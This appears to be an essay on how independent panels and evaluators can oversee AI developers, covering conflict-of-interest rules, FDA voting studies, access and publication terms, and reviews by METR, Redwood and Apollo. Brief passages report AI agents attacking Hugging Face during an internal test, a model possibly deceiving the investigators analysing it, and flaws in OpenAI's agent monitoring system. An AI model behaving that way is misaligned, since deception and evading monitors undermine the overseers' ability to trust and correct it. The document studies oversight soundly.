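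Kent Walker, the Google executive who announced the council, had said he wanted to hear what agenda its members would set. Google's employees and the groups James had criticised had no comparable say in the choice of members. A comment period like the one at the National Academies would have revealed the objection to James while Google could still change a provisional list. It might not have settled the matter, because Google seems to have wanted a range of political views and would probably have faced a protest from the other side if it had dropped its most prominent conservative.

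Google also appears to have published no procedure for removing a single member. It ended the whole council rather than keep everyone and face opposition from its own staff. Employees had no formal role in the council, but they had more influence over its fate than the council had over Google. Consulting them would also have been useful because an advisory body will learn very little from a developer's staff if they refuse to work with it.

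### The kinds of conflict

The objections to James concerned her public positions. Most conflict of interest rules deal mainly with money and do not cover such positions. Each of the eight interests below could affect how a member judges an AI developer. The examples are invented.

| Interest | AI example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | A member earns $40,000 a year from the developer and hopes to keep the contract | A flat fee, fixed in advance and paid by someone else |
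| Shares | A member owns stock in a chipmaker that would supply the training run under review | Sale of the shares, or recusal |
| Research grants | The developer pays for three of a member's doctoral students | Recusal, and disclosure by the university |
| Computing credits | A member's laboratory can run its experiments only on the developer's machines | Credits from a public source, or credits guaranteed beyond the member's term |
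| Early model access | A member's team gets each new model weeks before its rivals and publishes first | The same access for competing teams |
| Hopes of employment | A member's university contract is ending while the developer's safety team is hiring | A cooling-off period |
| Prior public positions | A member has written a book arguing that large training runs should stop | Members with opposing views |
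| The member's own profession | Mathematicians advise on AI-written proofs that could affect jobs and prizes in mathematics | Members from other fields |

A charter can cap fees and shares because they have a monetary value, but credits and early access are harder to value. They may cost the developer almost nothing, yet a researcher's next papers may depend on them. A member might sincerely declare "no financial interest" and still be unable to continue her work without the developer's cooperation.

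The last two interests in the table often come with expertise. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a critique of the experts who wrote treatment advice for Lyme disease, points out that members of such panels may advance their careers by citing their own research. It also quotes a report that found researchers who have built a career on a theory are likely to resist evidence against it. The National Academies treats a strong opinion as a bias rather than a conflict of interest, and tries to balance it with other members' opinions. Recusal would make little sense for a professional interest, because a panel on a mathematical question would then have no mathematicians.

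### Disclosure, recusal and waivers

GAO describes how the FDA screens members for financial conflicts before a meeting. Each member completes a confidential form listing investments, jobs, consulting work and grants that bear on the topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child. Officials compare the form with the agenda. If they find a conflict, they either exclude the member or grant a waiver that lets the member take part.

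The agency can grant a waiver only if the committee needs the member's expertise more than it needs to avoid the conflict, or if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's work. It must publish the type and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting. In January 2025, for example, it let a member with stock in two competing companies consider an injection for leg pain. The stock was worth between $25,000 and $50,000, less than 5 percent of the member's investments, excluding property.

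The FDA excludes members more often than it waives their conflicts. GAO's figures for the agency's drug committees from mid-2018 onward add up to 138 recusals and 52 waivers out of about 3,060 invitations. The cancer drugs committee had the most of both, with 57 recusals and 24 waivers. In *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH* (2024), Lurie, a former FDA official, compared criticism based only on waivers to judging a sieve by what slipped through. He also wants the agency to publish its reasons for recusals, which it generally does not do.

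The form also asks about relationships that only appear to be conflicts of interest, such as a close friendship with someone at the company. For these, the FDA can issue an authorisation, which is similar to a waiver but is not published. It granted 123 between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. The process relies on members' honesty because the agency's staff do not check the forms against other sources.

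A threshold spares officials from arguing over trivial holdings. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, which Lurie and colleagues published in 2006, describes an older FDA rule that automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000, or more than 15 percent of their net worth, invested in an affected company. The percentage test is useful because $40,000 may be a minor holding for a senior professor but most of a junior researcher's savings. Two American research funders at the time set a lower threshold for disclosure, at $10,000 of annual income or 5 percent of a company's equity, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*. Either system would be hard to apply to shares in a private AI company, because they have no public market price and their value can jump between meetings.

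Cooling-off periods deal with interests that have ended or have not yet begun. Some rules keep a consultant off a panel for a year or two after the last payment. The FDA's form covers speaking fees and expert witness work from the previous 12 months. Other rules bar members from taking a job with the developer for some time after they leave the panel. AI panels need restrictions on later jobs at least as much as restrictions on past payments, because a job at a leading laboratory may be worth far more to a young researcher than any fee for serving.

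US law sets a stricter default for the National Academies than for the FDA. The Academies may not appoint anyone with a relevant conflict of interest to a committee advising the government unless they determine that the conflict is unavoidable and promptly disclose it to the public. Whoever wants to appoint such an expert must therefore show that the conflict is unavoidable. An AI developer could adopt the same default for its own panel by adding one sentence to the panel's charter.

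Outsiders also need to know how officials apply such rules. GAO reports that in 2019 the FDA withdrew its published ten-step method for deciding who had a financial conflict. As of March 2026 the agency had not replaced it, although Congress had required new guidance more than 13 years earlier. The public can read the waivers but cannot tell whether the agency treats similar cases alike.

### How members with financial ties vote

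FDA committees vote on the record, so they are one of the few places where researchers can compare advisers' interests with their advice. The largest study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), covers 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members of drug committees on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It estimates how the odds of voting for the drug's sponsor, the company seeking approval, differed between members with financial ties and members without them.

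| Member's ties | Odds of a vote for the sponsor, relative to members with no ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Seat on an advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 |

If a member without ties votes for the sponsor with probability $p$, an odds ratio of $r$ changes that to

$$p' = \frac{r\,p}{1 - p + r\,p}.$$

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2016) found that when a member with no financial ties is equally likely to vote either way, a member tied only to the sponsor votes in its favour about 60 percent of the time. A member who sits on the sponsor's own advisory board does so about 83 percent of the time. Members who own part of the sponsor, or who give paid talks for it alone, are also more likely to vote in its favour.

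The advisory board result is the most relevant to AI companies and the easiest to misread. Companies presumably invite people who already think well of their products, so, as in the studies of research funding, the votes may reflect opinions that members held before joining the board rather than any effect of joining it. Either way, a member of OpenAI's or Google's advisory board would be a poor choice for a government panel judging that company's model.

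The result for members with several ties is only partly reassuring. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that these members may depend less on any one company, or may be more expert or more sceptical. She also worried that a biased adviser could take on extra ties to hide the bias. In drug approval, a competitor often loses when the sponsor wins, so ties to both create opposing incentives. Ties to several AI developers would offset one another in the same way on a question such as whose model is safer, but not on whether governments should limit large training runs, since most developers would prefer the same answer.

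Other researchers have found smaller effects, or none. Lurie and colleagues studied 221 FDA advisory committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found only a weak link between conflicts and votes. If the FDA had excluded every voter with a conflict, the margin would have been less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, but no result would have changed. The same paper describes a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, where members who had consulted for the makers cast 93 percent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 percent for the other members. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would instead have recommended taking two of the drugs off the market.

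After Pham-Kanter's paper, Lurie and other FDA staff studied ties that only gave the appearance of a conflict. Their paper, *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues, 2017), found no link between these ties and members' votes, though Lurie has since noted that the sample was too small to detect a modest one. Cooper and Golec's *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) found that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those with conflicts under a broader definition were less likely to.

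*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence on committee members but a much clearer pattern among members of the public who speak at meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The FDA screens members but only encourages public speakers to disclose their ties, so the contrast might show that screening works. It might also arise because companies pay supporters to attend.

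These studies suggest that the kind of tie a member has matters more than whether she has one. A charter that only counted ties would treat a small payment from each of five developers as worse than a seat on one developer's board, but Pham-Kanter's results suggest the opposite.

### Whether disclosure reduces bias

Disclosing conflicts of interest informs the audience but may have little effect on how advisers behave. In 2002 the FDA began requiring members to give more detail about their conflicts. Lurie and colleagues found that members did so, but the rates of conflict and recusal barely changed. The medical historian David Rothman, whose comments the Milbank Memorial Fund published alongside Pham-Kanter's results, expected doctors to behave differently once a public database listed their payments. The FDA figures from a decade earlier give his prediction little support.

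Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologists Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers were paid more when the estimates were too high. Those advisers exaggerated more if the volunteers knew about the incentive, perhaps because they felt the disclosure made it acceptable. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough. The effect may be weaker on a public panel, because scientists there have reputations to lose, unlike the anonymous advisers in the experiment. Still, a developer does not resolve its advisers' conflicts of interest just by publishing them.

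### The cost of excluding experts

The main objection to strict conflict-of-interest rules is that the people who know most about a technology have usually worked with the companies that make it. Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Reboot (Part II)* asks whether the FDA should exclude one of the world's few experts on a rare disease because she helped to run a trial. Recruitment became harder after Congress tightened the rules in 2007, according to Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts*. Cooper and Golec found that members' average expertise fell sharply after the change and that votes for approval went up. The law was meant to protect patients from lenient advisers, so it may have had the opposite effect. But the study is a before-and-after comparison, and the drugs under review may have changed too.

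*FDA Advisory Committees*, an earlier report by Golec and Cooper (2015), went further, finding that members with conflicts of interest were about 40 percent less likely than others to disagree with the FDA when the agency went on to approve a drug. The report uses the agency's decision as an approximate measure of whether members were right. But the FDA hears the committee before it decides, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the members were right. The institute that published the report had a Pfizer lawyer on its board of overseers, the sort of tie the report was about, though this does not refute the finding.

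One reply is to exclude only people with large financial interests, as the consumer group Public Citizen proposed in The Tan Sheet's *‘High Dollar’ Conflicts Should Nullify FDA Advisory Panelists*. I think the FDA's procedures already include a better one.

The committee can invite an expert with a conflict of interest to speak as a guest, but the expert does not vote. The expert doesn't need a waiver as long as they declare the interest on the record.

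The same division would suit AI. Few people outside the large laboratories have managed a training run on the largest scale, so a panel that refused to hear from anyone with a stake in such a run would be badly informed. A panel could question a developer's engineers, engineers from rival companies and paid evaluators as witnesses, and reserve votes for members without those ties. This works only if the voting members have enough expertise to understand the answers.

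### The bioethics boards at Geron and Advanced Cell Technology

Between about 1998 and 2002, bioethicists argued over whether they should take a company's money to judge its research. The US government did not fund work that destroyed human embryos, so private companies paid for it. Geron, a Californian biotechnology company, supported the university scientists who isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body. Its lawyer told Pharmaceutical Executive that the company had become interested in 1995, when few others were willing to get involved in the field.

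Geron's managers expected public controversy over the company's embryo research and wanted an outside opinion on its ethics. Thomas Okarma, the vice president of research and development, set up an Ethics Advisory Board in 1998, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Geron Corporation and the Role of Ethics Advice*. The executive in charge of the research therefore created the board that was to judge it, and he did so after Geron had begun funding the research. In 1999 the board published conditions for such research, including informed consent from embryo donors and a ban on reproductive cloning.

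Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts company trying to clone human embryos for their stem cells, had a similar board under Ronald Green, a professor of religion at Dartmouth. The Berkeley Daily Planet (2001) reported that the board's guidelines dealt mostly with handling embryos. They forbade the use of eggs bought from women for reproductive purposes and required scientists to destroy embryos before they were 15 days old. Green gave the Associated Press a short summary but would not release the full text.

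Both companies paid their board members for their time. Critics objected that the company chose and paid the ethicists, then cited their approval in public, and that an ethicist known for saying no might not be asked again. Some called Advanced Cell Technology's board window dressing. In 2002, Green and his fellow members responded in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, that the company's scientists and managers had listened to them. Defenders of such boards could also point out that no federal body was reviewing this research, and that professionals normally expect pay for the hours that careful review takes.

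Paying members a flat fee can answer part of the criticism, because it gives them no reason to approve a particular project, though they may still want to keep the appointment. At a 2005 meeting of CIRM, California's stem cell agency, one adviser disclosed unpaid seats on several boards and a paid one at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a research charity. The paid seat carried a flat annual fee that did not depend on the topics the board discussed or what it did.

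The 15-day rule is poor evidence for or against the board's independence. The press report noted that after about two weeks embryonic stem cells begin to turn into specialised tissue and become much less useful to scientists. The company therefore gave up little by accepting the limit. A rule that made it give up something it valued would be better evidence, and the restriction on eggs may have been one. Outsiders could not judge how far that restriction went, because they had only Green's summary.

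## What members may see and what they may say

An external advisory body can judge only what its members know about, and the developer holds most of the information they need. Suppose a developer asks a panel of unpaid professors with no ties to the company whether its staff can safely use a new model for research. It sends them a forty-page summary, answers their questions by email and lets them publish whatever they like. But the employee who wrote the summary left out two incidents that he considered minor. The professors might endorse the plan in good faith, and outsiders would believe them because they are independent.

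### Documents, models and staff

Documents are the easiest thing for a developer to share, and also the easiest to share selectively. Access to a model lets outsiders test a developer's claims, but its usefulness depends on which version they get. Outside testers have mostly received the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late to catch incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face, and that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would gain from wider access, but the attack did begin in an internal test, which supports its argument about timing.

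Conversations with staff may be especially valuable, because an engineer can tell members which file to ask for. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots". Employees will probably say less if their manager is in the room or chose them for the interview.

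Someone also has to decide which records are relevant. If members draw $n$ files at random from an archive in which a share $q$ of the files records a problem, the chance that they see no problem at all is about

$$(1 - q)^n.$$

If one in a hundred of a developer's files records a problem, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the developer picks the 300 files, members could see nothing wrong even if a quarter of the archive recorded problems. A charter can address this by giving members an index of all the files and letting them choose which to read.

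### Confidentiality, drafts and dissent

Members usually sign a confidentiality agreement before they see anything. A narrow agreement lists what they must protect, such as a model's design, and leaves them free to give their opinion. A broad one covers everything they learn, which could include the fact that the developer rejected their advice.

Developers also commonly ask to read a draft before publication, and they have good reason to correct factual errors and remove secrets. A right of approval also lets them withhold the whole report without explaining why. A right to redact particular passages is less drastic, and the harm it does depends on whether members may tell readers that something was removed and how much it mattered.

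Sometimes the developer reports outside testers' findings itself. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed AI companies about their safety practices, that it did this in its own documents about each model "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to judge what was relevant.

A joint report can conceal disagreement among members. If seven members of a panel approve a plan and two think it dangerous, a report in the panel's name that omits the objections misleads readers, even if the developer doesn't edit the draft. A charter can let any member attach a dissent and let anyone who resigns say why.

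Members may also need to warn a regulator about something they can't publish. American securities rules forbid agreements that stop people from reporting possible violations to the financial regulator, but a dangerous training run doesn't necessarily violate securities law. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but outside advisers are not normally employees. The simplest protection is a sentence in the confidentiality agreement saying that it does not prevent members from giving information to a public authority.

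### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, gave its panel of Independent Reviewers unusually generous terms. It announced the panel in February 2016, when it launched a health unit to work with Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) named nine members, including Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who chaired the panel.

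DeepMind Health's independent reviewers met four times a year to examine the unit's products, security and data-sharing agreements, and agreed to publish their findings in a report every year, according to the Science Media Centre's *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel*. Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that they had "unfettered access", their own budget and no non-disclosure agreements. They also seem to have been able to get outside expertise, since the appendices to their 2018 report include a study by Hu-tech, a firm that specialises in how people use equipment. The appendices also link to the unit's agreements with four hospital groups, so readers could check some of the evidence themselves.

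DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote a foreword to the reviewers' first report. Suleyman and King (2017) say in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that he wrote it before reading the report. If so, he at least was not editing the reviewers' conclusions.

The panel's first report raised concerns about data privacy and security, according to Mack's *Google's DeepMind Health independent review panel shares first annual report*. The most serious finding about the unit's data that year came from Britain's privacy regulator. It found that a hospital had illegally transferred millions of patient records to DeepMind, according to BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018). DeepMind had begun working with that hospital in 2015, before the panel existed, so the reviewers could not have prevented the original deal.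 But they also had no power to rule the transfer unlawful, however much they were allowed to read.

The second report, in June 2018, went beyond data handling. Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be 'more transparent about business model'* (2018) reported that the reviewers asked DeepMind to explain how it made its money. Lovett's *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat* reported that they also questioned its relationship with Alphabet, Google's parent company, and raised the risk that DeepMind could monopolise its field. DeepMind had recruited the reviewers and published replies to both reports, but the reviewers could not force it to change anything.

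Five months later, DeepMind announced that its main health app, Streams, and the team behind it would move to Google Health, according to the website of Royal Free London, the hospital group that first used the app. The reorganisation ended the panel by removing the unit it reviewed, with no need to censor the reviewers or dismiss them individually. A panel's charter could guard against this by applying to a product and its data, and by binding any other part of the company that takes them over.

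### The METR and Redwood reviews at OpenAI

The best-documented access terms in AI are for hired or invited evaluators rather than advisory panels, but a panel would need similar terms to check a developer's claims. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined OpenAI twice in summer 2026.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of a review of the July attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators agreed seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. Six resembled questions that METR had already published for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation, the effectiveness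 of its safeguards and its plans for fixing the problem, so the investigators could say much more about the agents than about the company.

OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

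For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. Wijk and colleagues say that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise the report. To check whether the larger set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript behind each one. The agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, but many transcripts had gaps, so the investigators believed the set captured a little over 90 percent of that activity. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would not have had the larger set or the time to test it.

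The investigators took no payment, but they used free credits for OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. There was so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. Sol was one of the models under investigation, and the investigators warn that they could not rule out deception in its analysis.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. The investigators could say whether redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions. They said that none had, apart from omissions marked in the text. One of these omissions concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

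In its general proposals for investigating incidents, METR had asked that outsiders be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar cases, according to The Decoder. OpenAI supplied transcripts and interviews. Without the model or the training data, the investigators could describe what had happened but not test why the model had learned to behave that way.

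In their other review, a pilot, METR and Redwood examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. One researcher from each group took part between 21 July and 11 August, escorted on site and using devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. This time the evaluators could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted. The two reviews overlapped and involved the same organisations, so the difference in terms seems to have come from negotiation and subject matter rather than any settled policy.

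### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress and pledged to admit outside evaluators with access like that of employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would work inside the companies and see models during development, but neither pledge gave them power over what the companies did next.

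The companies then had to negotiate terms. Both had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, partly because they feared leaking trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting carried in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The METR staff still could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

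Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. The third tier, which includes METR, has the widest access and similar publication rights.

OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators followed on 16 November. The table compares the two companies' main arrangements, using details from CNA and from OpenAI's and Apollo's statements as quoted by thezvi.

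| Evaluator | Task and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access for six people | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
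| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study of models' inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of tests of whether models behave as intended | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. A second, broader assessment depends on further agreement.

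Under OpenAI's terms, outside evaluators can do much less than employees can. Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo may speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names, and that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI told its critics that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

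I find the limits on subject matter more worrying than the missing chat access. thezvi points out that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He adds that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Justified or not, the dismissals give the remaining staff a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

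Both companies choose their own evaluators, and the support they provide varies. METR is funded by donations and accepts no fee, but developers give it access and computing credits, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Hatheway writes that researchers without a relationship with the laboratories often can't get full access, so METR could lose that access if it offends one. OpenAI supplies computing power for Apollo's and Transluce's tests. It also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to press reports that thezvi cites. Goodfire, to its credit, declined, but an evaluator that might one day sell itself to the developer has an interest much like that of a panel member hoping for a job.

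Anthropic pays Accenture, a large consulting firm, directly for evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to meet the requirement not to depend on Anthropic, but it would still have a profitable partnership to protect.

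Two METR reports of 5 November offer some evidence of how publication rights work in practice. They resulted from an agreement with Anthropic that was separate from the September pledge. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data, interviews with employees and a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But it judged that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold and that the public version of the risk report understated how fast development was accelerating. Anthropic let METR publish these disagreements in the month the company planned to sell shares to the public.

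Redactions affected the evidence more than the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that they are taking METR's word for much of the argument.

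### When secrecy is justified

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious because METR was already worried about the speed of AI development. It also suits Anthropic, which would want to keep those details from competitors even if they posed no danger.

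A developer has a stronger case for secrecy, at least temporarily, when disclosure would create a security risk. A report on a gap in OpenAI's monitoring could help someone exploit it before the company closes it. Unfinished results sometimes deserve protection too. A mathematical proof may contain an undiscovered mistake, and researchers keep interim results of clinical trials confidential so that early trends do not influence the participating doctors and patients.

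A damaging finding often contains a genuine secret. If a panel learns that a developer skipped a safety test to save three weeks, the developer can object that the report would reveal its training schedule. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI rules out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, but this doesn't help when the developer has another reason. The panel would do better to ask whether it could remove the secret and keep the criticism. In this case it could leave out the dates and still report that the developer skipped the test.

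Delayed publication works for secrets that lose their value. Software security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it in public, and a panel could do the same. The charter should set the length of the delay, because a developer that can keep extending it can block publication indefinitely. Competitors may have little use for a training method after a year, but instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous, so a panel should never publish them.

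Because a warning about a training run in progress can't wait 90 days, the panel could publish its conclusion at once and the supporting evidence later. A second reader the developer did not choose, such as a government laboratory, could also read the full report and say publicly whether the shorter version is fair.

Statements by employees need a different rule, since a developer may reasonably object to an outsider publishing an engineer's offhand remark as fact. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A panel could copy this arrangement and add a deadline of, say, two weeks, after which it may treat silence as a refusal and report it.

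## Bodies that can only advise

Companies have dropped products and changed plans after advice from bodies they were free to ignore. It is hard to tell how much the advice mattered, because a company may have had its own reasons for doing what its advisers wanted.

### How the mathematics group began

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) grew out of a dispute about credit. In early September 2026, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, published preliminary, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem asks whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down, and a correct solution earns a million-dollar prize. Infobae's *OpenAI creó un grupo asesor de matemáticos* (2026) reports Buckmaster's complaint that a team at OpenAI had learned of this work before it was public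 and used its greater computing power to finish first. OpenAI confirmed that it began working on the problem on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two mathematicians were making progress with AI. It released its own proof hours after Buckmaster gave his account. The company denies that it built on the pair's work without crediting them, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite*.

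On 11 September, winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They objected to companies using famous open problems to measure their models. El Comercio reports 27 medallists among the signatories, while The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) reports 25. According to Hairer, nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the letter by 22 September.

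The mathematicians OpenAI then approached declined to join a board of its own and formed a group themselves. One member, the Harvard professor Melanie Matchett Wood, told The Harvard Crimson that they did not want "any special relationship with OpenAI" and wanted to be able to advise any company. The other eight members are Martin Hairer, Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten, Camillo De Lellis, François Charles, Ravi Vakil, Ulrike Tillmann and Nikhil Srivastava. All nine are unpaid.

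At least one of the nine had already criticised the AI companies in public. Infobae names De Lellis as the only member who had signed the medallists' letter, but El Comercio also lists Hairer as a signatory, and Hairer describes the letter's conclusion as something "we" wrote. His own account is better evidence than Infobae's of whether he signed. A developer that chose its own panel might well have passed over someone who had just accused the industry of harming his field.

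AGMAI and OpenAI described the group's remit differently. *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (AGMAI, 2026), a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, says the group's purpose is to advise AI companies on how they interact with mathematical research and the people who do it. OpenAI's announcement of the same day, 21 September, described a narrower role. According to the summary in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026), the group would help assess new results, advise on how to publish them and give guidance on academic standards. It could also offer unsolicited advice and comment publicly on the company's effect on mathematics, but it would not advise OpenAI on how quickly to advance its internal mathematical research.

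The group's own announcement does not exclude the pace of OpenAI's research. OpenAI had no contract that could keep the nine unpaid professors from discussing that subject, and eight days later they asked the company to stop part of its research. OpenAI had already told the public that it was not seeking advice on the subject, which may have made the request easier to refuse.

### Why the members joined, and what critics expected

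Hairer joined mainly because mathematicians had complained about how AI companies published results, and one of those companies was now asking how to do better. He thought mathematicians would lose some of their standing to complain if they refused to answer, even if the company was asking in bad faith. He also thought it would be hypocritical to sign a letter demanding that companies deal with the problem and then decline to talk to them in order to avoid criticism. A refusal would also have helped OpenAI's public relations by letting it portray mathematicians as afraid of new technology.

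Hairer acknowledged that the nine members do not represent the range of opinion among mathematicians and that the companies can ignore them. He also thought it naive to expect the companies not to put their own gloss on whatever the group said. Jerome Buzzi, who replied to Hairer's post, doubted that the work was useful at all, arguing that a company with any interest in academic standards could easily have hired mathematicians to explain them. AGMAI publishes its advice, however, while hired consultants would normally give theirs in private.

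Hairer's prediction about public relations came true in a small way almost at once. Rai's article says that OpenAI "has formed an independent advisory group", and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* repeated in October that OpenAI had formed it. The group's founders had turned down that arrangement. Readers of those reports would credit OpenAI with setting up a panel that it had wanted but did not get. The newspapers seem to have made the mistake themselves, which suggests that a developer can gain credibility from an independent group without misrepresenting it.

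### The Institute's ties to Google

The members owe OpenAI nothing, but the institutions they work for have ties to one of its main competitors. *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative* (Kohli and Rives, 2025) announced that Google would give five research institutions money and access to its AI systems for mathematics. Four of the nine members work at three of these institutions: De Lellis and Witten at the Institute for Advanced Study (the group's host), Hairer at Imperial College London, and Srivastava at the Simons Institute at Berkeley.

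The assurance that AGMAI's members accept no payment does not cover the money Google gives their employers. The sums may be small next to these institutions' budgets, and mathematicians at a large university may have nothing to do with the programme. Still, an administrator at the Institute who wanted Google to renew its support would have some reason to worry if the group criticised Google.

The group's first recommendations suggest that it did not hold back to protect Google. It asked every AI laboratory to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use, even though one stated aim of Google's initiative is to find mathematical problems that AI could help with. But a pause might have hurt OpenAI most, since it had just moved ahead of its competitors, so the request could also have helped Google. A better test of the group's independence would be a release by Google,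 which it has not yet had to judge.

AI companies have since offered mathematicians more money. OpenAI and Anthropic have each pledged $5 million to a fund at the Simons Foundation, a large charity that funds research, to give some mathematicians access to their models, according to Infobae. Tao told The Observer that Anthropic also pays mathematicians to write up and formalise its models' solutions, so the company chooses who writes the papers. None of this money goes to the group, but it may make new members harder to find, because each programme leaves fewer leading mathematicians with no ties to the companies.

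### The recommendations of 29 September

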